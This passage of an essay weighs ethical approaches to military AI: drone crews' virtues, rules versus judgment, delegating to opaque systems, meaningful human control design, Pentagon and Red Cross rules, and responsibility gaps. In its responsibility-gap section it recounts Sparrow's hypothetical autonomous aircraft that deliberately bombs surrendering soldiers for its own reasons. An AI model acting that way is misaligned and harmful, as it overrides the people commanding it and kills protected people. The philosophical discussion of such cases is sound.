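She considers reversing the automation of war altogether, but thinks armies find automation too useful to give up. Instead she would allow it only where human judgment is consistently and gravely inadequate, and leave other decisions to soldiers. AI could then help soldiers judge better by drawing their attention to morally important features of the battlefield, or by showing them how well their habits match their army's standards of courage and restraint. Before the Minab strike, such a system might have shown the targeting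 officer a recent satellite image with the football field circled, so that the officer still made the decision but had better information.

### Which virtues does a drone operator need?

Physical courage is the traditional military virtue, but a drone crew thousands of kilometres from its target seems not to need it. (Many crews are much closer, including Ukrainian pilots, who work near the front and are in constant danger.) Robert Sparrow argued that distant crews may kill people but do not engage in combat, so any courage they show is not specifically martial. Jesse Kirkpatrick replied that they do engage in combat, and that they have things to fear besides physical danger, such as acting wrongly or letting their comrades down.

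In *Virtues and Rules in War*, Rebera and Wood (2025) think this exchange ended in deadlock. Peter Olsthoorn, in *Ethics for Drone Operators*, calls it somewhat semantic, which seems right. He concludes that these operators mainly need moral courage, the willingness to uphold a principle when colleagues disagree and may despise you for it. Moral courage may be rarer than physical courage. Rebera and Wood cite Norman Dixon, a psychologist and Second World War veteran, who thought that most men fear disgrace more than death or injury.

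Olsthoorn takes his best example from Peter Lee, who has written a book about Britain's drone crews. A Reaper crew was watching a Taliban target on a motorbike, and everybody present thought the shape on the back seat was a parcel, except an acting sergeant on her first day as a supervisor. She thought, correctly, that it was a child, and she stuck to her judgment against all of them.

The crew could not apply any rule about children until somebody said that the figure in the images was a child. The sergeant needed the skill to recognize this and the courage to keep saying it. She cannot have learned either from supervising crews, so she must have already had both, perhaps from earlier work with such images.

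One story cannot show how often this happens, and people presumably retell this one because she was right. Olsthoorn points out that she would have been just as brave if the shape had been a parcel, but might have found it harder to speak up the next time. He also thinks armed forces praise moral courage but often make life difficult for people who show it, especially when a mission is at stake.

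He considers three ways of teaching ethics to drone crews. An army could replace the traditional list of virtues with one that suits the job, adding wisdom, temperance and justice, which rarely appear on military lists. It could instead keep the old names and widen their meaning, so that loyalty extends to the principles of the profession as well as to the unit, and respect extends to foreigners. This may be difficult. Early drafts of the US Army's 1999 leadership manual asked soldiers to respect the enemy, but the final version did not.

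The remaining option is to rely less on virtues and more on rules, or on weighing the consequences for everybody equally. Olsthoorn thinks it is a lot to ask an infantryman to give foreign civilians equal weight, because he often cannot protect them without endangering himself. A distant drone crew can protect them at no risk to itself, so an army can fairly expect more of the crew. In the end, Olsthoorn wants crews to learn about virtues, rules and consequences together.

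Sparrow doubted that the traditional virtues could survive distance from the battlefield. He argued, for example, that mercy requires compassion for a particular person, and that a screen may not convey enough of that person for a crew to feel it. Rebera and Wood answer with the case of Ruslan Anitin, a Russian draftee whom Ukrainian drones chased up and down a trench in 2023. He came out, raised his hands and begged for his life. The pilots suspected a trap but hesitated, and after a short discussion officers of their brigade ordered them to take him prisoner. A drone then guided him to the Ukrainian lines. The pilot who first found him later said, "I still felt sorry for him".

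So a pilot can feel pity for a man on a screen, at least when the man is visibly pleading. Sparrow also worried that drone crews kill "by committee", which leaves no individual free to show mercy. Officers made the final decision about Anitin together, but they might never have discussed it if the pilots had not hesitated.

### Rules for people with time to follow them

Marcus Schulzke and Neil Renic think that operators who fight from a distance should follow more rules. On Rebera and Wood's reconstruction, Schulzke argues that rules reduce doubt about what to do, make people act more alike, and make conduct easier to review. A rifleman under fire may be unable to work through a complicated rule, and it would be unfair to demand it of him. A distant crew can usually rest between missions and can wait without endangering its own members, so an army can fairly give it more rules and stricter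 ones. Renic adds that as weapons have reduced the danger to their users, the ideal of the good warrior has moved away from accepting risk and towards restraint and obedience to the laws of war.

Rebera and Wood reply that Renic mostly describes a change without showing that it is for the best, and that an operator may show restraint because he is virtuous. Against Schulzke, they argue that rules are clear only when the situation is. A good person and a good rulebook will readily agree in an easy case, but in a hard case somebody has to interpret the rule, which takes the same practical wisdom that virtue would. If a rule gives a clear answer where a good person would be torn, they think that is a reason to suspect the rule.

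Rebera and Wood also accuse Schulzke of a double standard. He says that reviewers must look into an operator's motives to know whether an act was virtuous, but can check obedience to a rule from conduct alone. Rebera and Wood answer that reviewers could judge both virtue and obedience by conduct, or both by motive, and neither approach would then have an advantage.

This answer doesn't refute Schulzke's point about oversight, at least for plain rules. For example, a rule might forbid a strike on a vehicle until two people have identified everyone in or on it. An investigator can tell from a recording whether they did. To judge from the same recording whether the crew acted bravely, she would first have to decide what bravery required, and another investigator might disagree. An army also rarely needs to know why a crew held its fire, because the people in the vehicle survive either way.

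But this rule would not have saved the child on the motorbike. Two people could have identified a man and a parcel, and the crew could have fired without breaking the rule. A better rule might have let any single objection stop the attack, but somebody would still have had to object.

Rebera and Wood concede that virtue is no faster or more reliable a guide than rules in a hard case, and that people who follow rules or weigh consequences need practical wisdom just as much as those guided by virtue. In their view, the real effect of distance is to give operators more time to deliberate, so armies should expect better decisions from them. They want military schools to concentrate on practical wisdom, whichever moral theory the teachers prefer, though they acknowledge that this is difficult.

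### When judgment runs out

In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading an American Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight that would last twenty-seven. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls that intercepted radio messages showed the enemy tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location. A gunshot wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

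He thinks AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions between them. But he does not want AI to make the decisions in close ground combat, because he thinks such decisions require judgment and that AI only computes. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in simpler surroundings, such as the open ocean or high altitude. His position is close to Vallor's proposal, although he arrives at it from experience.

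His story shows that a leader can need better information. It is weaker evidence that the leader should make the decision, since he had elite troops and plenty of support and, by his own account, still got it wrong. A machine might have done no better, because every report he had supported the same conclusion. His character clearly mattered afterwards, when he took responsibility at once and made it clear that he had given the order.

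Wood and Rebera describe judgment as a limited resource that fatigue, stress and too many decisions deplete. Twenty hours of fighting is this kind of strain, though Ramos does not blame tiredness. Rest restores judgment, so Wood and Rebera conclude that "a nap is sometimes the operationally sound decision". They also argue that a veteran commander uses up less of it on a given decision than a novice.

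They use this idea to say when a commander should hand work to an opaque system. By default, she should not. She should consider it only if she expects to run out of the judgment she needs for coming decisions and cannot recover it in time. Even then, she should first look for more predictable software, or for people with capacity to spare.

In their example, an adversary is mobilising aircraft and ground forces but has not attacked. The commander can manage for now, but if the enemy opens a second front or starts sabotage behind her lines, she will no longer be able to think properly about everything, and nobody else has time to help. She could carry on alone and make small lapses that add up to a disaster. Or she could let a system analyse part of her surveillance data, launch interceptors when preset conditions are met, or find and destroy targets entirely on its own, but only incoming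 missiles and drones. Choosing between these options also takes judgment, so she needs the honesty to foresee her limits and the courage to admit them.

A commander also has to know the system. Wood and Rebera compare this to the way a skilled handler knows an animal, from small cues that show what it is about to do and when it is near its limit. A commander could come to know a system this way without being able to explain how it works. If she knows it only slightly, she should restrict where and for how long it operates, and if she doesn't understand it well enough to set those limits, she should not use it.

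The comparison is helpful for training but may make opaque systems sound easier to read than they are. A handler can see when a dog is tired, but recognition software may report the same confidence when it has completely misidentified a target. A dog also changes little from one week to the next, while an update can change software overnight, and the handler would have to learn its behavior again.

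### Can anyone use this standard?

To explain how their standard would prevent deskilling, Wood and Rebera imagine a "judgment meter" that starts at 100 and falls toward 0 as a person uses her judgment. Someone who has delegated tasks to an opaque system should finish the day close to zero. If the meter is still high, she delegated too much and should reflect on how to do better.

This penalizes ordinary caution. Suppose a commander starts with 100 points, and the day is equally likely to demand 70 or 110. If she delegates nothing, she has an even chance of running out, so she hands over tasks worth 10 points. On the hard day she finishes at zero. On the easy day she finishes with 40 and has supposedly delegated too much, although her choice was sensible given what she knew in the morning. It would be fairer to judge her by what she could reasonably have expected, as the law does with proportionality.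 She would probably also want to keep some points in reserve in case the enemy attacks at night.

Another problem is that nobody can see the meter, so the commander has to estimate the reading herself, and she will be worst at this when she is exhausted. The idea still gives her a useful question to ask before a mission, but an investigator could do little with it afterwards. Hours without sleep and the number of decisions in a shift are cruder measures, but other people can check them.

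Applied strictly, the standard would also require a rested commander to do a task herself even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. If an opaque missile-defence system is better than any person, keeping officers in practice seems a poor reason to leave it off. Vallor's test handles this case better because it allows automation of tasks that people consistently do badly.

Who creates the shortage of judgment also matters. The commander in the example is defending, so the enemy sets the pace. On the first day of the war with Iran, American commanders largely set the pace themselves. They attacked so many targets that officers could hardly think carefully about each one. Those officers might have concluded that they had to rely on software, but attacking fewer targets would also have conserved their judgment. Wood and Rebera do say that people who are running low on judgment should reduce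 the number of decisions they face, and an attacker should do this before delegating decisions to software.

Wood and Rebera admit one gap in their argument. People may always hand over the same task first because it saves them the most effort, and they will then lose that skill even if they delegate only when they must. If the task is checking targets, the army will end up with the unskilled supervisors Vallor warned about. Wood and Rebera have no sure remedy, but they hope that people who reflect on their own abilities will notice the decline.

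### Who decides that an operator is fit?

Some officers lack the honesty or self-knowledge to recognise their limits. Wood and Rebera think the superiors of such officers should not let them decide whether to use opaque systems. They say this is nothing new, since a good commander already gives a soldier in distress precise orders and less freedom.

In *Keep the Human in the Loop*, Reed, a veteran of Ukraine's International Legion, recalls wanting his first confirmed kill in the summer of 2022. He asked his platoon commander for permission to drop a grenade from a small drone on a Russian observation post. The sector was quiet, and the commander refused because the Russians would take revenge and nobody needed to die. Reed writes that restraint is human, and adds, "So is its collapse." He had held his fire in Iraq when there were women and children in his sector, but this time the restraint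 came from his commander.

The commander in this story was close by and knew what his man wanted. A superior who oversees hundreds of people knows each of them less well, and assessing them takes some judgment of his own. He may also have the wrong idea of good character. If he wants targets approved quickly, he may think a subordinate who keeps objecting has poor judgment. The acting sergeant could easily have got a bad report if she had been wrong about the parcel. Olsthoorn mentions research suggesting that stress, lack of sleep and pressure from colleagues may influence conduct more than character does. If so, even a fair superior could pick someone who behaves well on the base but badly when short of sleep.

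Wood and Rebera treat character as one safeguard among several. They compare safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, which an army can stack so that no hole goes all the way through. But they rely on superiors to remove unfit people, which works less well near the top of the hierarchy. According to CNN's sources, senior commanders bypassed the warnings before the Minab strike. Few people were in a position to take the decision away from them.

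## The case for dividing the task between design, training and institutions

Arkin's ethical governor relies on people to set its certainty threshold and enter the locations of hospitals, and Vallor's skilled supervisors need an army that lets them practise and tells them when they are wrong. Some writers therefore think that conduct in war depends on the machine, the operator and the organisation together, and that each needs its own safeguards. They consider it a mistake to choose between the machine and the operator.

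*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) points out that no single person makes all the moral decisions behind an attack. It cites an analysis that divides the path to an attack into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the strike itself. The paper counts any decision that affects human values as a moral one, even if the effect comes much later. By that standard, whoever set up the system that kept the 2019 note about Minab separate from the targeting database made a moral decision, probably without realizing it.

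### Control as a design requirement

Van Diggelen's group, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, treats meaningful human control as a requirement for designers. In its view, people must make every moral decision, and the design must give them the time and information to do so properly.

Steen, van Diggelen and colleagues (2022) say in *Meaningful human control of drones* that the operator needs information about the present situation and the possible consequences of her choices. She also needs the freedom to interpret the machine's output and use her own judgment. If the design leads her always to accept the output, or always to ignore it, she has very little control.

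The operator also has to be able to act at a useful moment. Under "prior control", people make decisions before the moral problem arises, for example by choosing where a drone may fly. Under "real-time control", they decide as it arises. Prior control gives the operator more time to think but less knowledge of the situation than real-time control does. Van Diggelen and colleagues would settle as much as possible in advance and keep real-time control for late adjustments.

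A system is badly designed if it hands control to a person too late for them to act. If a self-driving car returns the wheel to its driver in the middle of an emergency, she may get the blame for a crash she could not have prevented. Researchers call her position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs an impact. A supervisor who had a veto over an interceptor but only half a second to use it would be in the same position.

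Finally, the machine has to detect when it should stop. The Pentagon's rules, for example, require a weapon to break off an attack or request further input from the operator if it cannot complete the attack within the intended time and area.

It is harder to tell when a machine has started making moral decisions itself. Van Diggelen and colleagues think a guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made before launch. They are less sure about a mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain ship, or an uncrewed vessel with orders to "neutralize" whatever it classifies as a threat. They leave the boundary to expert judgment. They also exclude any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. This seems too strict, because it would exclude a warning that the target might be a school as well as Maven's ranking of weapons.

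### Two soldiers and an unarmed drone

Steen and colleagues work through an example with a surveillance drone. They chose an unarmed drone to avoid the polarised debate about autonomous weapons, although its reports could still lead to an attack.

In a fictional scenario from Steen's group, two soldiers on a United Nations peace mission use a drone to watch an area where insurgents are active. The drone plans its own route, circles buildings to see them from several angles, and flies home if somebody jams its radio. One soldier studies its output on a tablet with a decision-support system and proposes how to classify people and objects. The other leads the team, talks to headquarters and makes the decisions. The drone is highly automated, but the soldiers still have a lot of control. The group takes this idea from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who treats automation and human control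 as separate scales, so more automation need not mean less human control.

They then redesign the drone and the tablet from four ethical perspectives.

Utilitarianism judges an action by its consequences. The drone scores each option for the troops' safety (t), the feelings of the local population (p) and its own chance of returning to base (r), and adds them up:

u = 5t + 3p + r

Flying high scores 2, 0 and 2, for a total of 12. Flying low scores 2, −2 and 1, for a total of 5, with the −2 because it upsets people on the ground. The drone flies high, and the weights make no difference here because flying high scores at least as well on every count. If flying low gave a better view and raised the troops' safety score to 4, its total would be 15 and the drone would fly low. With a population weight of 5 instead of 3, that total would fall to 11 and the drone would stay high, so the person who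 sets the weights makes a moral decision before the drone takes off.

Soldiers using the utilitarian tablet make the harder comparisons themselves. When the drone cannot classify an object, the tablet displays green and red bars showing the object's likely benefits and dangers to civilians and troops. Soldiers can recalculate these for a smaller or larger area and period, up to about 100 kilometres and 48 hours, though estimates for longer periods are less certain.

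Deontology starts from duties and rights. The drone follows fixed rules, such as staying out of a certain area. When the soldier examines an object, the tablet displays duties that might apply, such as the duty to protect civilians under the Fourth Geneva Convention, and suggests consulting a commander. It can also record the consultation for later investigators. The soldier still has to decide whether a duty applies and what to do if duties conflict.

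Relational ethics concerns how people depend on one another. The drone flies around a religious building instead of over it, as a sign of respect. If it finds a hospital, the tablet shows the manager's name and photograph, with a note that the hospital also distributes food and water. A soldier would see that damaging it could leave people hungry as well as without doctors. A photograph of the head teacher might have stopped somebody at Minab, but only if the software had searched a database that listed the school.

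Steen and colleagues use virtue ethics to change the tablet more than the drone, because they think morality happens in people. The drone could learn from its earlier missions and from other drones. The tablet reminds the soldier of virtues that the situation may call for, and of someone who showed them in a similar case, such as a fictional Lieutenant Jones on a peace mission in 2018. Ideally, the soldier already knows the case from training. After the mission, the soldiers discuss their actions in a debriefing, which gives them some of the correction that Vallor thinks operators need.

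Steen and colleagues want to combine the four perspectives. They call their design a thought experiment and do not test it on soldiers. They doubt that anyone could use all four perspectives in the middle of an operation, and suggest trying them first in briefings, debriefings and training. They leave open who decides which perspective takes priority. In Arkin's governor, a prohibition always comes before any weighing of harms. On Steen's tablet, a large green bar might appear beside a duty that forbids the action, and a tired soldier would have to choose between them.

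### Orders for a machine that nobody can watch

A tablet is of little use when events move too fast for a person to follow, when they move too slowly for anyone to keep paying attention, or when one person has to oversee a whole swarm. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an advance control directive for these situations. The idea comes from medicine, where patients can use an advance care directive to record what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. A commander would likewise record, before deployment, what a machine may do when the commander cannot direct it.

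Preparation matters as much as the directive itself. The people who write the directive would first work with the system during its development, in exercises and in simulation. In simulation, they would slow down a fast system until they could follow each decision, and speed up a slow one so that a long voyage held their attention. After an incident, investigators could compare what happened with what the commander had authorised.

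One of Devitt's examples of a risky deployment is a fleet of uncrewed underwater vehicles crossing a stretch of ocean. They carry no weapons, but they might damage a protected reef or stray into another country's waters. With invented figures, a directive for them might read:

- Survey the marked area for 30 days.
- Stay at least 2 kilometres from the reef and 5 kilometres outside foreign waters.
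- Record other vessels but do not follow them.
- If the estimated position could be wrong by more than 500 metres, surface and ask for instructions. If no answer comes within six hours, return to base.
- This directive lapses if anyone changes the software.

The commander would sign it after watching the whole voyage at high speed in simulation.

The comparison with medicine is weaker when the machine carries weapons. A patient's directive concerns her own body, while a commander's concerns other people's lives. A doctor can also ask what the patient would have wanted in circumstances she did not foresee, but a machine has to apply the commander's limits as its software interprets them. Devitt acknowledges that it is an open question whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for this, and she proposes a method without saying what the limits should be. In uncertain situations, the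 survey fleet can safely go home, but a ship might be lost if its missile defence is slow to respond.

### What is the control for?

Whether an advance directive gives people enough control depends on why they want control. Davidovic (2023) argues in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* that people who call for human control often fail to identify its purpose. She describes five common purposes and sketches how these lead to different institutional designs.

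Safety, responsibility and dignity are familiar reasons for wanting human control, and they can require different things. If an army only wants fewer mistaken attacks, it should give each task to the person or machine that does it best, which might sometimes mean less human involvement. If it wants somebody to be answerable, it needs records and a commander who understood what she signed. If it thinks human dignity requires a person to consider each human target before an attack, a directive signed a month earlier is not enough. The concern about dignity hardly arises with Octopus, whose targets are uncrewed drones, but it would be a reason not to use the same arrangement against infantry.

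An army could meet one demand for control and fail another. American commanders say of Maven that "a human always makes the final decision". This may help to establish who is answerable, but it does not show that the attacks are safer.

### Can an institution make its people worse?

Vallor worries that soldiers will lose moral skill if machines make their decisions. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, thinks she misidentifies the source of this danger. He objects that she treats military virtue as a special kind of moral thinking, which he finds implausible as psychology and troubling as ethics. According to *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (Lucas, Syse and colleagues, 2023), Hovd holds that professional roles and institutions partly define military virtues, so institutions are also the most likely source of ethical deskilling.

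The acting sergeant who saw a child on the motorbike is an example of how this could work. She had the skill and the courage, but questioning the others was also part of her job. If her force had told supervisors only to confirm the pilot's classification, or had judged them by how quickly they did it, she would have had less practice at objecting, even if no AI had been involved.

If Hovd is right, removing the software would not by itself restore moral skill, and an army that kept the software could still protect that skill by changing the job. Vallor would probably accept part of this, since she admits that armies can deskill people with legalistic templates. But the effects of software and job design are hard to separate. An army that buys targeting software to strike 1,000 targets a day also changes what it expects of the officer who approves them. The officer may then have no time to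 check a target and no chance to learn what happened to the last one.

### How the Pentagon divides the work

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is an official attempt to divide these duties. The version that took effect in January 2023 requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", rather than "meaningful human control", and its glossary does not define "appropriate".

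| Who | What they must do |
|---|---|
| Designers | Make the controls and the weapon's status easy for trained operators to understand. Make the weapon break off or ask when it cannot keep within its limits |
| Testers | Test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat it. Test it again after changes |
| Trainers | Teach operators and commanders what the weapon can and cannot do, and review the training periodically |
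| Commanders | Use the weapon only as its design, testing, training and approval allow, and obey the law of war and the rules of engagement |
| Senior officials | Review many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use |

These duties depend on one another. The armed services must certify that operators have had the right training, but trainers can teach only the limits that testers have found. If a new version of the software substantially changes how an approved weapon works or what it attacks, the senior officials must review it again.

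The senior review does not apply to weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, or to supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against incoming missiles and other objects. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

The directive does not apply to unarmed drones like Steen's or to software that is not part of a weapon system, so it is unclear how much of it would apply to Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. This would require a new definition, but it would bring the rules closer to covering the part of the process that failed at Minab.

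The rules are changing. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 version of the directive as the latest. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. One aim, according to a press release from the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defense secretary a week later, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect people if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' judgment. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared. The deadline fell in early September, and a revised text may divide the duties differently.

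The pressure for speed matters because the other duties depend on testing. If testers have less time to find out when a weapon fails, trainers will have less to teach and commanders will set limits on weaker evidence.

### If everyone is responsible, is anyone?

People who share a duty may each rely on somebody else to carry it out. Before the Minab strike, Palantir and some of the staff using its software apparently each left it to the other to check old data. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

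Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon's shared duties are not being fully met. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. It asked about six principles for responsible AI set out in a 2021 Pentagon memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their projects' requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the systems after deployment. The office that helps to teach the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and was unlikely to fill the rest. The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and most of the officials had taken at least first steps towards following the principles.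 Still, assigning a duty to monitor does little good if the people building the system don't know who has it.

Making the operator solely responsible would avoid this confusion, but it would also put her back in the moral crumple zone. She did not write the software or maintain the database, and she may have had only a minute to decide.

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) offers a better answer, which is to identify in advance the people who must prevent particular failures. It also recommends that the future handlers of an AI system help train it, as military dog handlers do with their dogs, so that they see when and how badly it makes mistakes. Investigators would know whom to question after a bad attack, and the handlers would have had a reason to prevent it. A complementary approach, which Lucas and colleagues attribute to Patrick Taylor Smith, is to hold people responsible collectively.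 This might help with the responsibility gap, but it seems less likely to make a particular person check a particular building.

Some simple arithmetic shows what dividing the task can and cannot do. Suppose three people each check every proposed target, and each catches 80 per cent of the bad ones. If their mistakes are independent, the share that gets past all three is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent

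If they all consult the same faulty database and miss the same targets, 20 per cent get through, which is no better than one check. And if each relaxes because the other two are checking, and catches only 40 per cent, the result is:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or 21.6 per cent

Several checkers who share the same information and rely on one another can do slightly worse than one careful person. An army that adds checks therefore has to give the checkers different sources of information and have each one work as if there were no others.

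Each checker also needs the power to stop the process. The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab in 2019 wrote them down. If one named person had been responsible for entering such notes in the targeting database, with the power to suspend the entry until someone looked at a new image, the school might have come off the target list years before the strike.

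## The case for legal limits on what machines may decide

Some philosophers, and many of the governments that discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, want the law to reserve certain decisions to kill for people. Better software, a braver operator and a named person in charge of the database could each make a targeting system safer, but supporters of this limit think it should apply however well these safeguards work.

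### Who answers for the robot's crime?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the phrase "responsibility gap" in 2004, for harms caused by machines that learn. Three years later Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about war in *Killer Robots*. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the aircraft had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument runs roughly like this:

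1. An army can fight justly only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. It would be unfair to blame the programmers. They may have warned the army of the risk, and a machine that learns will do things they neither intended nor foresaw.
3. It would be unfair to blame the commander, because her orders did not settle what the machine chose to do.
4. It makes no sense to blame the machine, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
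5. Nobody else is left, so armies should not use such machines.

Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, who are not to blame for everything their grown children do. Michael Robillard replied in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018) that the machine makes no real decisions, so the people who wrote and installed its software are responsible. His argument seems right for Arkin's governor, whose rules a person can read, but it works less well for a neural network. Engineers choose the network's training examples but may have been unable to foresee what it would learn from them. They could still be at fault for careless testing or for hiding the weapon's limits from the buyer.

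The step about the commander looks weakest. People are often responsible for risks they choose to take, even if they cannot control what happens next. A driver who takes a lorry with doubtful brakes down a steep street cannot avoid every pedestrian, but we blame him for setting off. A commander who sends a poorly understood weapon into a town has done much the same. Marcus Schulzke, who wanted more rules for distant operators, pointed out that armies already hold commanders responsible for crimes they should have prevented, even though soldiers make their own decisions.

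Sparrow could answer that when a soldier commits the crime, the soldier is responsible too. And if the commander chose a well-tested weapon and used it within its limits, and a massacre still followed, it is hard to see what she did wrong.

Few critics blame the machine. Arkin's ethical adaptor disables a robot's weapons as its "guilt" rises, but the robot doesn't care about losing them. Sparrow thinks a robot that could suffer enough for punishment to make sense would be a moral person, so there would be little point in sending it to die in a soldier's place. He compares the robots he has in mind to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to take the blame.

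In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare autonomous weapons to other engineered products. Regulators decide how often a bridge or a machine may fail. If it meets a reasonable standard and still fails, the victims may have suffered a terrible accident without being wronged. If the standard was too lax, the regulators are to blame. The comparison is useful, but people who cross a bridge benefit from it, while civilians under an autonomous weapon bear the risk for somebody else's advantage. They could reasonably ask for a much stricter standard.

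In *Resolving Responsibility Gaps for Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), Patrick Taylor Smith argues that the people behind an autonomous weapon can be collectively responsible for what it does, even if none of them would be responsible alone. States already have a similar responsibility in law, since they owe compensation for violations by their armed forces whether or not a court convicts anybody. Whether this satisfies Sparrow depends on what purpose he wants responsibility to serve. A group or a state can admit the wrong and pay the victims' families, but it cannot go to prison, and a criminal conviction usually requires a person who intended the harm or knowingly risked it.

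After these replies, the responsibility gap is much narrower than Sparrow thought. It covers harm that careful people could not have foreseen, from a weapon whose behaviour nobody fully specified. This is a good reason to forbid unpredictable weapons, but little reason to forbid an interceptor like Octopus. Putting a person in charge does not guarantee that anyone will answer for the harm either. People approved the target at Minab, and months later the Pentagon had still not published its report.

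### Would it be wrong even if the machine made no mistakes?

In 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued that it might be wrong for a machine to decide whom to kill even if it complied with the law, because no person would have considered whether this human being should die. The machine would treat its victim as a match for a pattern. The victim would also have nobody to appeal to. When Ruslan Anitin begged for his life in a trench, a Ukrainian pilot felt sorry for him. An autonomous drone could not have pitied him, even if it had recognised his raised hands as a surrender.

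Governments now hear this argument at the Geneva talks too. OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, a participant's account in Korean, reports that the Holy See's delegate quoted Pope Leo XIV's view that a machine's calculations can never replace moral judgment.

The usual objection is that war has never offered its victims this kind of dignity. An artillery crew cannot see the people its shell will kill, and those people cannot plead with the crew. The roboticist Amanda Sharkey, who is worried about autonomous weapons, warned in 2019 against resting the case mainly on dignity, partly because people mean different things by it. The wishes of potential victims also matter, and if a robot at a checkpoint were half as likely as a frightened soldier to shoot a family by mistake, most families would presumably choose the robot.

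A commander who activates an autonomous weapon over a particular valley for an hour makes a similar decision to one who orders artillery fire there, since both decide that attacking the place is worth the deaths. The difference is clearest when the machine sorts individual people into those it will kill and those it will spare, which a shell never does. Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect* (2016), thinks that social meaning may matter here too, as it does in the treatment of the dead. If most people regard being killed by a robot as an insult, an army that uses robots to kill people may insult them, whatever its intentions. This is a real reason for restraint, though it would weaken if people got used to the idea.

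### Killing as a system

Arkin hoped that robots without anger or fear would commit fewer crimes. Neil Renic and the political theorist Elke Schwarz think this hope overlooks how much harm people have done coldly. In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) they connect autonomous weapons with the history of systematic killing, in which organisations sorted people into categories and killed them by routine. They warn that a system that processes people as data encourages its users to value those people less. It also breaks the killing into small technical tasks, so that the people who perform them stop feeling that they are making a moral choice. Soldiers who hesitate or feel disgust at an order can slow a massacre, and a smoothly running system has fewer such people.

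An obvious reply is that the worst systematic killings were crimes because of whom their leaders wanted to kill. An army could also be systematic about sparing people, by checking every target against a list of schools. And people driven by hatred have killed on an enormous scale without much technology, as in Rwanda in 1994.

Renic and Schwarz can accept all of this, because their claim is about what happens to restraint. It is most persuasive where a system lets people kill quickly and in large numbers. It is hard to believe that anyone gave each target on the first day of the war with Iran as much thought as a single air strike might once have received. But those targets came through Maven, and people approved them, so the argument applies at least as well to decision-support systems, including Lavender, the Israeli software that marks people as suspected militants. A law that covered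 only autonomous weapons would not address most of what worries Renic and Schwarz.

### What the Red Cross would forbid

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a special role in promoting the laws of war, wants a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. In August 2026 it proposed wording to governments in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The ban on targeting people would cover any lethal autonomous weapon that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target profile represents a person.

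The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawfully killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, which may use force only as a last resort, and to armed groups and criminals, who might modify them.

For the weapons that remain legal, the ICRC would allow only targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships, radars and missiles. Other objects become lawful targets only because of their use, purpose or location. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. Unlike a tank, the bus might be civilian again by the time a weapon sent to find it arrives.

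The ICRC's rules would probably still allow Octopus, because it targets uncrewed military drones. They would probably also allow an autonomous missile that looks for tanks, although it would kill the crews inside. That should trouble anyone who strictly accepts the dignity argument, since nobody will have considered those particular people either. The rules correspond more closely to the risk of mistakes than to concerns about dignity.

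Arkin would presumably object that the ban rules out robots where they might help most, at checkpoints and in towns, where frightened soldiers kill civilians. His case would be strong if anyone had shown that robots do better there, but nobody had when he wrote, and on present evidence the benefit lost to a ban is hypothetical. If the evidence changed, the ICRC would have to rely more on its worry about police and armed groups.

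Virtue ethics can help judge rules like these, as well as the people who live under them. Aristotle thought lawmakers make citizens good by giving them good habits, which suggests asking what habits an army would acquire under a proposed rule. The philosopher Michael Slote asks instead whether a law expresses good motives in its makers. Vallor's proposal to automate only what people consistently do badly passes the first test, because she chose it partly to keep soldiers in moral practice.

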